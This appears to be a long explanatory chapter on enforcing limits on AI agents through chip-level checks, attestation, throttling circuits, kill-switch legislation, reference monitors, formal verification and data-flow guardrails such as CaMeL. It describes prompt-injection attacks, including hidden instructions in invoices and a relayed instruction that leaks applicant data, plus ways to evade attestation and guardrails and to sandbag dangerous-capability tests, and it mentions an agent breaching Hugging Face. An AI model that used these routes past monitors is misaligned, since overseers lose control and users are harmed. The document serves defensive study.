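An AI chip fetches blocks of numbers from memory, multiplies and adds them, and exchanges results with other chips. Counters on the chip can record the number of operations, the volume and pattern of memory traffic, the power draw and the data passing over links to other chips. Designers can also give the chip a secret key, so that it can answer a distant server's signals in a way that nobody without the key can imitate.

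| Observation | A rule it can settle | A similar rule it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | The chip does at most 10²⁰ operations a day | Nobody uses the chip to train a dangerous model |
| Links to other chips | At most 64 chips work together | The owner has no second cluster |
| Time taken to answer a signal | The chip is within 600 km of a server | Nobody abroad is using the chip |
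| Licence with an expiry date | The chip stops when the licence expires | The licence holder obeys the law |
| Signature on start-up code | Only approved firmware loads | The approved firmware has no bugs |

The location rule relies on the speed of light, c. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the answer arrives after t seconds, the distance d between them satisfies

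d ≤ ct/2

An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. Internet routes are slow and indirect, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit.

The observation limit applies to the rules in the last column because they depend on facts outside the chip. For example, a hospital and a fraudster can run the same model with the same pattern of arithmetic.

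### From signed start-up code to attestation

A firmware check begins before any ordinary software runs. Designs differ, but a typical sequence has five steps:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program that the manufacturer has built into it permanently.
2. This program calculates a hash of the next piece of firmware, a short number that changes if the code changes. It uses the manufacturer's public key to verify the signature on that hash, and halts if the signature is wrong.
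3. The approved firmware checks the next piece of software in the same way, and so on up the stack.
4. At each step, the chip adds the new hash to a running record called a measurement.
5. A distant computer sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the measurement with a private key that should never leave the hardware, and the distant computer compares the measurement with the one it expects.

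The last step is attestation. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The measurement m also protects the order of the record, because each new value depends on the previous one:

m′ = H(m, H(code))

Here H is the hash function. Software that loads late can add to the record, but it can't remove what came before.

Signature checks can stop unapproved code from starting, whereas attestation only gives another party evidence for deciding what to do. For example, an AI company could refuse to send its model to a rented server until the server attests that it is running the company's security software.

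A valid signature shows who approved the code, but approved code can still have flaws. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so chips often keep a counter and reject versions with a lower number. The measurement describes the code as it was when it loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug to alter the running program's behaviour.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

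A company that offers an AI agent online may advertise a guardrail (a check on the agent's messages or tool calls) but not run it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to expose this. The developer puts a public program containing the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that other programs can't read or alter. The hardware measures this program by computing a cryptographic hash of it. The developer's private agent then loads inside the program, so its inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail.

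For each request x and response r, the program calculates Hash(x, r), and the environment signs the hash together with the measurement. A user can check that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the public code, and that the hash matches the conversation. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's instructions.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in 100, and verification detected every change. The isolated environment made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. The server cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent.

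The same experiments show why Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples in their test data, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. If the guardrail missed an unsafe answer, the user would still receive a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

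Users can verify the guardrail only if it is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against a private copy until a harmful answer gets through. If the surrounding program has a flaw, the developer's agent might also execute commands inside the isolated area and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, and no executable code.

The proof also covered less than a user might assume. In the experiments, the attested program sent text over the Internet to Llama Guard, which ran on an outside service. The attestation covered the code that requested a verdict but not the model that produced it, so the user had to trust the service to run the right model.

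Such a proof is more useful when the guardrail is exact. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) examines the rules for an agent that buys supplies for a company. One rule is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, which software can enforce by checking each vendor against a list. Proof that this check controlled every order would nearly prove that the company followed the rule, provided nobody had tampered with the list. Another rule is that the agent should rank suppliers fairly. Koch considers this too open-ended for an automatic check before each action and assigns it to audits and human review. Attesting to a "fairness guardrail" would prove only that a program had produced a score, not that the ranking was fair.

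### What the physical attacks of 2025 changed

Attestation relies on the private key staying in the hardware. In 2025 several research groups showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat this protection with inexpensive equipment. They placed a device between the processor and its memory modules, where it could observe or redirect the encrypted traffic. Some processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address to the same result, and the groups could work out secrets from the repetitions. Some of the attacks recovered the keys used for attestation.

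Someone with a stolen key can sign any measurement, including one for software that isn't running. The signature still verifies, but that no longer shows that it came from the protected hardware. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but until then the key from one opened server may be enough to let many false servers pass the check.

The damage therefore depends on who has physical control of the machine. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, the developer rented a server in Amazon's building and could not attach a device to it. Users had to trust Amazon, which Jin and colleagues openly accepted. The problem is much worse when the hardware's owner is the suspect. A smuggler could try to extract a chip's key and install it on a computer near the approved location, so that this computer answers the location signals on time. Processor makers have generally not promised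 protection against such attacks, but a rule meant to restrain the chip's owner has to withstand them.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes the most ambitious design for chips whose owner may try to tamper with them. The design is meant to let rival states verify each other's use of AI chips without revealing their models or data.

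Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. The enclosure would also contain the AI chip's memory, so the wiring that the 2025 attackers tapped would be out of reach. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. It could sign statements about what the chip had done, and optionally block work that broke a set of rules. The owner might control these rules, or a group of states might have to approve each change jointly. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the processor could stop the chip if its owner failed to install regular updates, for example every three months.

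Petrie and colleagues propose many uses, including:

- checking a chip's approximate location, or stopping it outside an approved area
- requiring a current licence for very large computations
- allowing a model to run only on approved devices with particular safeguards
- proving that a model scored below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities
- proving how much computation went into training a model

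Guarantee processors would use signed receipts to track how much computation goes into a model. Each processor would record how many operations contributed to an intermediate result and pass this receipt along with the result. Adding the receipts, without counting any work twice, would give the total for the finished model. The devices could then sign the statement "this model took fewer than L operations" without revealing the exact number.

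Receipts can also support a claim that something didn't happen. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days they can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If receipts account for 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations of weather simulation, then any secret training run on those chips used at most 0.2 × 10²⁴. The owner would need to account for idle time too, because an inspector can't otherwise distinguish it from hidden work. The calculation also excludes chips the inspector doesn't know about, which is why the proposal also calls for monitoring chip factories.

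A developer could hide some computation by running a large model elsewhere, using its output as training text, and declaring the text as ordinary data. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but expect it to be solvable. They are less optimistic about tests of dangerous abilities, since a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

They also abandoned part of the original idea, in which chips would enforce an internationally agreed, updatable set of rules entirely by themselves and never report to anyone. They concluded that many safety rules are too imprecise for a chip to check, and that early devices would need physical inspections and a register of owners. If a device accepts new rules, whoever approves those rules could also abuse that power. Requiring several rival states to agree reduces this risk, and using the devices only for verification removes the power to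 switch them off.

Even a perfect device would have no information about what people do with its results, so it could separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only if the computations differed. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security flaws, where the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### A rule about purpose: the mining limiter

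In 2021, graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded computers for solving puzzles. Nvidia wanted its GeForce cards to go to gamers and planned a separate range of processors for miners. In February it released a card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The protection involved the driver (the software that controls the card), the card's firmware and the chip.

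Nvidia said that the driver looked for particular attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm, but didn't publish the details. The algorithm used memory in a way that games rarely do. Each attempt at the puzzle required 64 reads of 128 bytes each, from scattered positions in a table of several gigabytes. That is 8,192 bytes per attempt, so a card that could read 360 billion bytes a second was limited to about 44 million attempts a second.

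Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. That spring, Nvidia strengthened the limiter and extended it to other cards. By August 2021 a mining program had recovered about 70% of the normal speed, and in May 2022 mining software restored all of it. The limiter had slowed many miners for a little over a year. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the restriction from its drivers soon afterwards.

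Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because the network accepted only answers from one exact algorithm. Miners could rearrange the work or change its pace, but they couldn't replace it with a different calculation. AI developers have far more freedom to change how a model works.

Even so, the limiter could detect only an algorithm, not why someone was running it. It slowed a gamer who mined overnight to help pay for the card, but at first it didn't slow a warehouse full of cards mining other currencies, because it wasn't built to detect their algorithms. Nvidia's aim concerned who bought the cards and why, which the limiter couldn't detect and which could only be found out in the shops and warehouses themselves.

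### Slowing AI down inside the chip

A chip can also limit AI work without judging its purpose. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes circuits that would slow a language model while it runs. Ma and Forzani argue that switching off a whole chip is too drastic when the threat is uncertain, and that a slowdown can increase with the level of suspicion.

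Their circuits restrict the chip's access to data. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, which is smaller and much faster than the main memory. Three of the four controls affect a large cache shared by the whole chip. One reduces its usable size, another delays each request to it, and the third limits how often it can supply data. The fourth control restricts access to a smaller memory inside each processing unit.

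A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer a fragment at a time, and the controls affect these two phases differently. Ma and Forzani simulated an Nvidia A100 chip running typical calculations from both phases. They cut each resource to one-eighth of normal, or made the delay eight times longer.

| Control | Loss of speed when reading | Loss of speed when writing |
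|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer cache answers | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to the smaller memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss of speed makes a task take five times as long. Suppose a request normally spends a fifth of its time on reading and the rest on writing. Lengthening the cache delay would make the request take about 4.2 times as long, but shrinking the cache would make it take only 1.8 times as long. An operator would need at least two of the controls to slow every kind of request severely.

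The circuits are small. Each control adds at most about 11,000 one-bit storage cells. Three of the controls took effect on the reading phase within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts the longest of these to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Either delay is short enough for almost any use.

Ma and Forzani also ran six other kinds of program, including scientific and graphics work. The cache controls slowed these much less than they slowed the language models, but the control on the smaller memory considerably slowed one physics simulation because it uses that memory heavily. These results come from simulating one chip design, though nearly all AI chips share the general dependence on memory.

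The proposal assumes that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits, and no software can control them. Ma and Forzani leave the decision about when to use the circuits to a separate detector, for which they suggest two forms. The chip itself could classify the model's behaviour, which would require large advances in understanding how models work internally. Or a trusted authority could send a signed command, which an attacker might intercept or block.

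With an expiring licence, like the one Petrie and colleagues propose, a chip would run slowly unless it regularly received permission to run fast. Blocking those messages would slow the chip, so an attacker would gain nothing by it. But a network failure would also slow honest users.

Slowing the invoice agent by 80% would delay a fraudulent payment but not prevent it. If somebody is watching, they might have an extra minute to notice an attack that would otherwise take 15 seconds. An operator with unrestricted chips elsewhere could also make up the lost speed by using more of them.

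### Two bills in Congress

US lawmakers are considering hardware location checks in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement: within a year of enactment, exported chips must have a security mechanism that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion.

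The options for the mechanism include inspections and statements by companies as well as signals from the chip itself, and Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, because an owner who can predict a visit can move the evidence beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that negotiators might add to the annual defence bill.

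The Chip Security Act would help enforce the property that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This property concerns the chip's location, so a signal can provide good evidence for it if the key is secure. The property doesn't cover a person in a forbidden country who rents an approved chip over the internet.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. It would apply to systems whose development used over $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a serious incident had occurred, and defying the order could cost a company up to $20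 million a day.

The bill doesn't require the switch to be in hardware, so a company could use the ordinary software that manages its data centre. Under the bill, the department must also consider requiring gradual measures, including slower model output and less computing power. Circuits like those of Ma and Forzani could provide these measures at a layer the model can't reach.

The property to enforce here is that the company's system stops after a valid order, and a company can enforce it without understanding what the model was doing. Deciding whether to give the order is much harder. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use shutdown switches, what the switches would turn off and when that would be justified. The House bill does name the official in charge, but its definition of a loss-of-control scenario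 covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Taken literally, this definition could include an invoice agent that records false matches to finish its work sooner.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. In that breach, an agent built on OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

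At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. A safety group quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) hoped the next Congress, with Democrats controlling both houses, would advance it. Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill-switch bill in September, but it had no date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

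### Limits that need no understanding

The best argument for hardware checks is that every action of an AI model requires computation, whatever the action means. A limit on computation therefore also limits actions that nobody has thought to forbid. If each action needs at least k operations and the chip allows B operations a day, the number of actions N satisfies

N ≤ B/k

Suppose the invoice agent's model uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each fragment of text, and handling an invoice takes 5,000 fragments. Each payment then takes 10¹⁵ operations, so a daily allowance of 10¹⁸ operations permits at most 1,000 payments. A forged receipt or a hidden instruction can't raise this limit. An agent that switched to a smaller model could make more payments, but it would be less capable.

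The limit is crude because some harms take little computation, such as a single payment that empties an account. It suits harms that grow with the amount of computation, such as training a very powerful model or running a million copies of an agent. A chip can reduce these dangers without distinguishing good work from bad. The limit becomes outdated as developers find ways to do more with fewer operations, which is one reason Petrie and colleagues propose updatable rules.

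A complete stop needs even less information. Once the chips running an agent halt, the agent can send no more requests from them, however well it had deceived its operator or the filters higher in the stack. The stop doesn't recall a payment that the bank has already received or halt a copy of the model on someone else's chips. Stopping the computer that controls a moving machine may not make the machine safe either, so the machine needs its own physical interlock.

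## Checks in the runtime

A chip can limit how much an agent computes, but it can't distinguish a request to pay a supplier from a request to read a file. The runtime receives each request with a name and arguments, so engineers can write rules there about payees, amounts and files. A 1972 study for the US Air Force gives the standard account of what makes such rules hold against a hostile program.

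### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Some of them would write their own programs, so a spy among them could try to take control of the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that commercial systems could not withstand such an attack, because their designers had planned only for accidents.

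Anderson's panel of experts recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a table of what each user may do, such as read or write, and blocks anything the table doesn't allow. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, including attempts by the operating system itself.
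- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

The second volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), equates small size with being able to prove the monitor correct. Ordinary testing gave poor evidence that a system was secure. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and if one team had failed, a more skilful team might still have succeeded.

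Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and the hardware suspended its check while most of the operating system ran, so the check didn't cover every attempt to access data. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

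A monitor can meet all three requirements and still enforce a table that grants the wrong permissions. It also relies on correct identification of users, locked buildings, protected communication lines and working hardware, which Anderson left to other measures. Identification is a particular problem with AI agents, because an agent acts under the company's identity even when it has become a confused deputy.

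### One payment through the runtime

Suppose the invoice agent decides to pay $20,000 for the pumps. In a carefully built runtime, the request might pass through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. So far this is only text.
2. The tool interface converts the text into a request with a fixed form. It rejects the call if a field is missing or the amount isn't a number.
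3. A policy check compares the request with the company's rules and records, such as the supplier list and the total paid that day. It can allow the payment, refuse it or ask a person.
4. A separate payment tool takes the bank account from the supplier list and the bank password from a store that the agent can't read.
5. The sandbox confines the agent and the tool to the files and processes each of them needs.
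6. The network gateway lets only the payment tool connect to the bank.
7. The bank's reply comes back, and the runtime adds it to a log that the agent can't edit.

Only the policy check applies the payment rules. It runs on every attempt, as Anderson requires, only if the sandbox and the gateway block all the agent's other routes to the bank.

NVIDIA recommends credentials that are limited in scope, short-lived and easy to revoke, and considers it safer still if the agent never receives them.

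### A proof that covers every action

Tests of a runtime cover only the actions the testers thought of, but Moon and Varshney proved a result that covers every action the tool interface can express. Their method, containment verification, makes no assumptions about the model, so the result applies to helpful and hostile models alike. In the proof language Dafny, they represent the AI as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. The proof checker has no information about which action the procedure will return, so it has to consider all of them.

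The invoice agent might have four types of action: read a file, pay a supplier, ask a person, or stop. The proof would hold whichever files, suppliers and amounts the AI chose, in any order and for any reason.

Moon and Varshney describe the software around the AI with two models. The abstract model is a simple account of how the software should behave, and the implementation model describes how it works step by step. In both, an action changes the software's state and produces an event, such as a payment order. If the software refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect.

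Let m and i be states of the abstract model and the implementation, and let f and e be their events. The policy Π judges each step of the implementation, and Π* judges each step of the abstract model. A relation R pairs matching states, and a relation Q pairs matching events. The implementation refines the abstract model if it meets three conditions:

1. The starting states match: (m₀, i₀) ∈ R.
2. Suppose that m and i match, and that action a takes the implementation from i to i′ with event e. Then the same action can take the abstract model from m to some m′ with some event f, where (m′, i′) ∈ R and (f, e) ∈ Q.
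3. For every such pair of steps, Π*(m, a, f, m′) ⇒ Π(i, a, e, i′).

The theorem assumes that the abstract model satisfies Π* at every step for every possible sequence of actions, that the implementation refines the abstract model, and that both models have a next step for every action. Under these assumptions, every step of the implementation satisfies Π, whatever the AI does.

The proof starts with any run of the implementation. The starting states match, and by the second condition each step of the run has a matching abstract step with the same action, so these steps form a complete abstract run. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so the abstract run is safe. By the third condition, the implementation's run is then safe too.

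The theorem covers events in a model of the software. To extend it to effects in the world, Moon and Varshney add an assumption called effect exclusivity: every external effect available to the agent passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. Together, the theorem and this assumption imply that every external effect satisfies the policy. The assumption is Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run, and the proof doesn't establish it. Engineers have to ensure it with a sandbox and code review.

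For the invoice agent, the policy might allow payments only to listed suppliers and cap the total at $200,000 a day. If the assumption holds, even a fully hostile agent can't break either limit. Better training of the model couldn't guarantee that.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework. They proved that the framework reads files only inside one folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

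The guarantee does not cover truthfulness, timing problems, or faults beneath the interface, such as bugs in the programming language's own software, the operating system or the hardware. It is also nearly worthless if the interface is too broad. For example, if the interface permits "run any command", the proof shows only that the agent used a permitted action.

The policy itself can also restrict nothing without anyone noticing. In one experiment, Moon and Varshney's template for safety rules had no field for what the agent did. The language model left the nearest field blank, so the rule about that field applied to nothing. Dafny still accepted the proof, and the specification passed three extra quality tests. Similarly, software that never records a payment would satisfy the rule "every recorded payment went to a listed supplier".

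### Tracking where data came from

A limit on payees and amounts applies equally to a payment the user wanted and one prompted by a hidden instruction. Information-flow control can distinguish some of these cases by labeling each piece of data with its source and keeping the label as programs copy the data or combine it with other data. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this method to AI agents.

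CaMeL builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted text, and a reading model handles the untrusted text but can't call tools. An invoice payment would take four steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, extracts the payment details and pays.
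2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the details, it passes the invoice to the reading model, which returns values such as an amount.
3. The interpreter labels these values as coming from the invoice. Anything the program calculates from them gets the same label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. For example, the policy could refuse a payment if the bank account number came from an invoice and not from the supplier list.

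A hidden instruction in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the planning model has already written the program. But it can still make the reading model return a false account number, so the policy must also check the labels.

Planning in advance makes agents less capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, with no policies set. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before that output exists, and stronger models seem to do this better.

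Policies can reduce task completion even more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without policy checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model.

Among the attack runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the checks and none of 588 succeeded with them. On this benchmark, the checks stopped few extra attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks. But about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations required a tool call that the planned program would never contain. The policy checks would have more attacks to stop if an attacker concentrated on changing values, such as account numbers.

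Garby and colleagues recovered most of the lost tasks with their own agent, Randori. Its planning model can approve specific uses of untrusted data before it has any contact with that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly showed that the payment details came from the file, as the user had asked. Refusing all such payments would stop the attack but also make the task impossible. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers found this case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop.

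The invoice agent does this job constantly, because outsiders write every invoice it reads. A company can reduce the danger by taking the bank account from the supplier list and the amount from the purchase order. The agent then takes little from the invoice except the order number.

The tracking can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL that works roughly as follows. A program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public and the program can send an email that depends on it. As with the rival's quote in the price negotiation, the leak depends on what the program would have done with different data. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to show that their own language prevents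 such leaks, except for what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes.

Runtime checks can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled this instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction and sent the email to the outsider.

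Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels. The separate channels lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

### How many rules can software enforce exactly?

Many rules can be checked without tracking data. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (April 2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how far agents' policies could be turned into fixed rules, which they call symbolic guardrails. The first obstacle was that most policies are too vague. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe"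 without defining it.

Hong and colleagues then analysed the requirements for an airline's booking agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. After they removed statements that weren't requirements on the agents' behaviour, 126 remained. Fixed rules could enforce 93 (74%) of them. The table gives the results with GPT-5 on ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Requirements that fixed rules can enforce | Runs with a violation, without fixed rules | Tasks completed without fixed rules | Tasks completed with fixed rules |
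|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as comparing a tool's arguments with a database or requiring the user to confirm an action. For example, the booking software can refuse to cancel a flight that has already flown, a decision the benchmark's software had left to the model.

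Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds among the requirements that fixed rules could not enforce:

- the agent's manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral
- a ban on invented information
- the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's
- common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks"

A designer can sometimes use a cruder rule instead. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

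Violations fell to zero with the fixed rules switched on, which was inevitable because the same rules defined what counted as a violation. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. The car assistant and the medical agent completed more tasks, a statistically significant improvement, and nothing suggested that the rules made any of the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues think this is because each refusal comes with an explanation, so the agent can correct its mistake and try again. CaMeL reduces usefulness more because it restricts how the agent plans, whereas these rules affect only the calls that break them.

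The 74% figure applies to benchmarks, not companies. Researchers wrote two of the three policies, and language models wrote most of the third. Some of the rules protect better against mistakes than against manipulation. To cancel a ticket, the agent must supply a customer number, and the rule checks that this customer owns the ticket. A manipulated agent that had the real owner's number could supply it. Taking the number from the customer's login instead would prevent this.

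### Fixed rules with a judging model

Requirements that depend on meaning still need some kind of judgement. Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed a gateway that combines fixed rules with a model that judges context. The company sets the policies for each agent's gateway, or sidecar, on a central system that the agents can't reach. By default an agent can't send data anywhere. For each task it gets narrow permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

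A router in the sidecar classifies each request by type, risk and the sensitivity of the data. If a clear rule applies, the router sends the request to an engine that checks fixed permissions and limits. Otherwise, it sends the request to the judging engine. The sidecar then allows, changes or blocks the request, or asks a person.

Tran and colleagues use a standard from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that the right to pass on information depends on its context. The relevant facts are the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it was shared. They want to turn this standard into a function that always gives the same answer for the same facts. But a person or a program still has to decide whether a paragraph contains medical details and whether a task requires them. If a model makes those decisions, its mistakes carry over into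 the function's answers.

Using a model as the judge brings back part of the weakness that fixed rules remove, because the judge is likely to be as unpredictable and open to manipulation as the agent. Running it separately helps, since an attacker who controls the agent doesn't automatically control the judge. But the judge still has to read text that the attacker may have influenced. In Ray's tests, a short false claim of prior approval misled most of the judges.

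The possible damage depends on how the two engines work together. Let F be the set of requests that the fixed rules permit, and J the set that the judge approves. If every request has to pass both, the runtime permits only

F ∩ J ⊆ F

Even an attacker who completely controls the judge then can't get anything through that the fixed rules forbid. But the Chicago router sends each request to only one of the two engines, so a request that goes to the judge may lack this protection. An attacker could try to disguise a request so that it goes to the judge. Under NVIDIA's rule, signals of risk may reduce an agent's access but never increase it, which would prevent this problem.

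With both checks in force, a deceived judge might let an agent send a user's medical details to an approved restaurant-booking service, but the fixed rules would still block an unlisted address. The company is no worse off than with the fixed rules alone, unless it has loosened those rules because it trusts the judge.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that uses fixed rules for most decisions and a language model only for the hardest cases. Fokou tested it by sending 280 harmful requests straight to the checks, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default settings stopped all but three (98.9%), and the strictest settings stopped them all. Fokou designed both the system and the tests, so an independent attacker might find more weaknesses.

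### What Nvidia means by "authoritative"

In an August 2026 post, Nvidia's security teams separate controls that influence an agent, such as its training, prompt and harness, from runtime controls that limit what it can do. They consider both necessary but write that "only one is authoritative", referring to the runtime controls. A runtime with the same policy and the same verified facts makes the same decision every time.

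Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because the post promotes the company's own runtime, OpenShell, and gives it the authoritative position in the stack. But the reasoning doesn't depend on that product. It follows Anderson's requirements that a monitor resist tampering and run on every attempt, and a prompt or a harness that users can modify doesn't meet them.

But being able to refuse a request doesn't give the runtime information about the results of requests it allows. NVIDIA acknowledges that a policy can be wrong and that external outcomes can remain uncertain. If the connection to the bank fails just after the payment tool sends an order, the runtime can block a second attempt until someone has asked the bank whether the money moved. NVIDIA also wants the system that performs an action to check high-impact effects. For a payment, that may be the bank's system rather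 than the company's runtime.

### The invoice rules and their limit

The runtime can enforce most of the rules that a company would want for its invoice agent:

| Rule | What the runtime needs | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only listed suppliers | A protected supplier list | Yes |
| Pay no more than $50,000 at a time | The amount in the request | Yes |
| Send only one payment order for each invoice | A protected log | Yes |
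| Pay no more than the agreed price | The purchase order | Yes |
| Pay only if the database contains a receipt | A protected receipts database | Yes |
| Pay only if the goods came | The contents of the warehouse | No |

Suppose the company has $400,000 of unpaid orders, and its database contains receipts for $150,000 of them. Without the receipt rule, a fully hostile agent could pay out $400,000, though only to suppliers the company had ordered from. With the rule, it could pay out at most $150,000, all of which the company owes if the receipts are true.

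If one of the receipts is for an empty pallet, the runtime will still approve the payment. Containment verification would prove only that the software had applied the receipt rule correctly, and CaMeL's labels would show only that the entry came from the company's own database. To prevent the loss, the company would need better evidence from the warehouse, such as a second person's count of the pumps before anyone records a receipt.

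## Checks on the model's output

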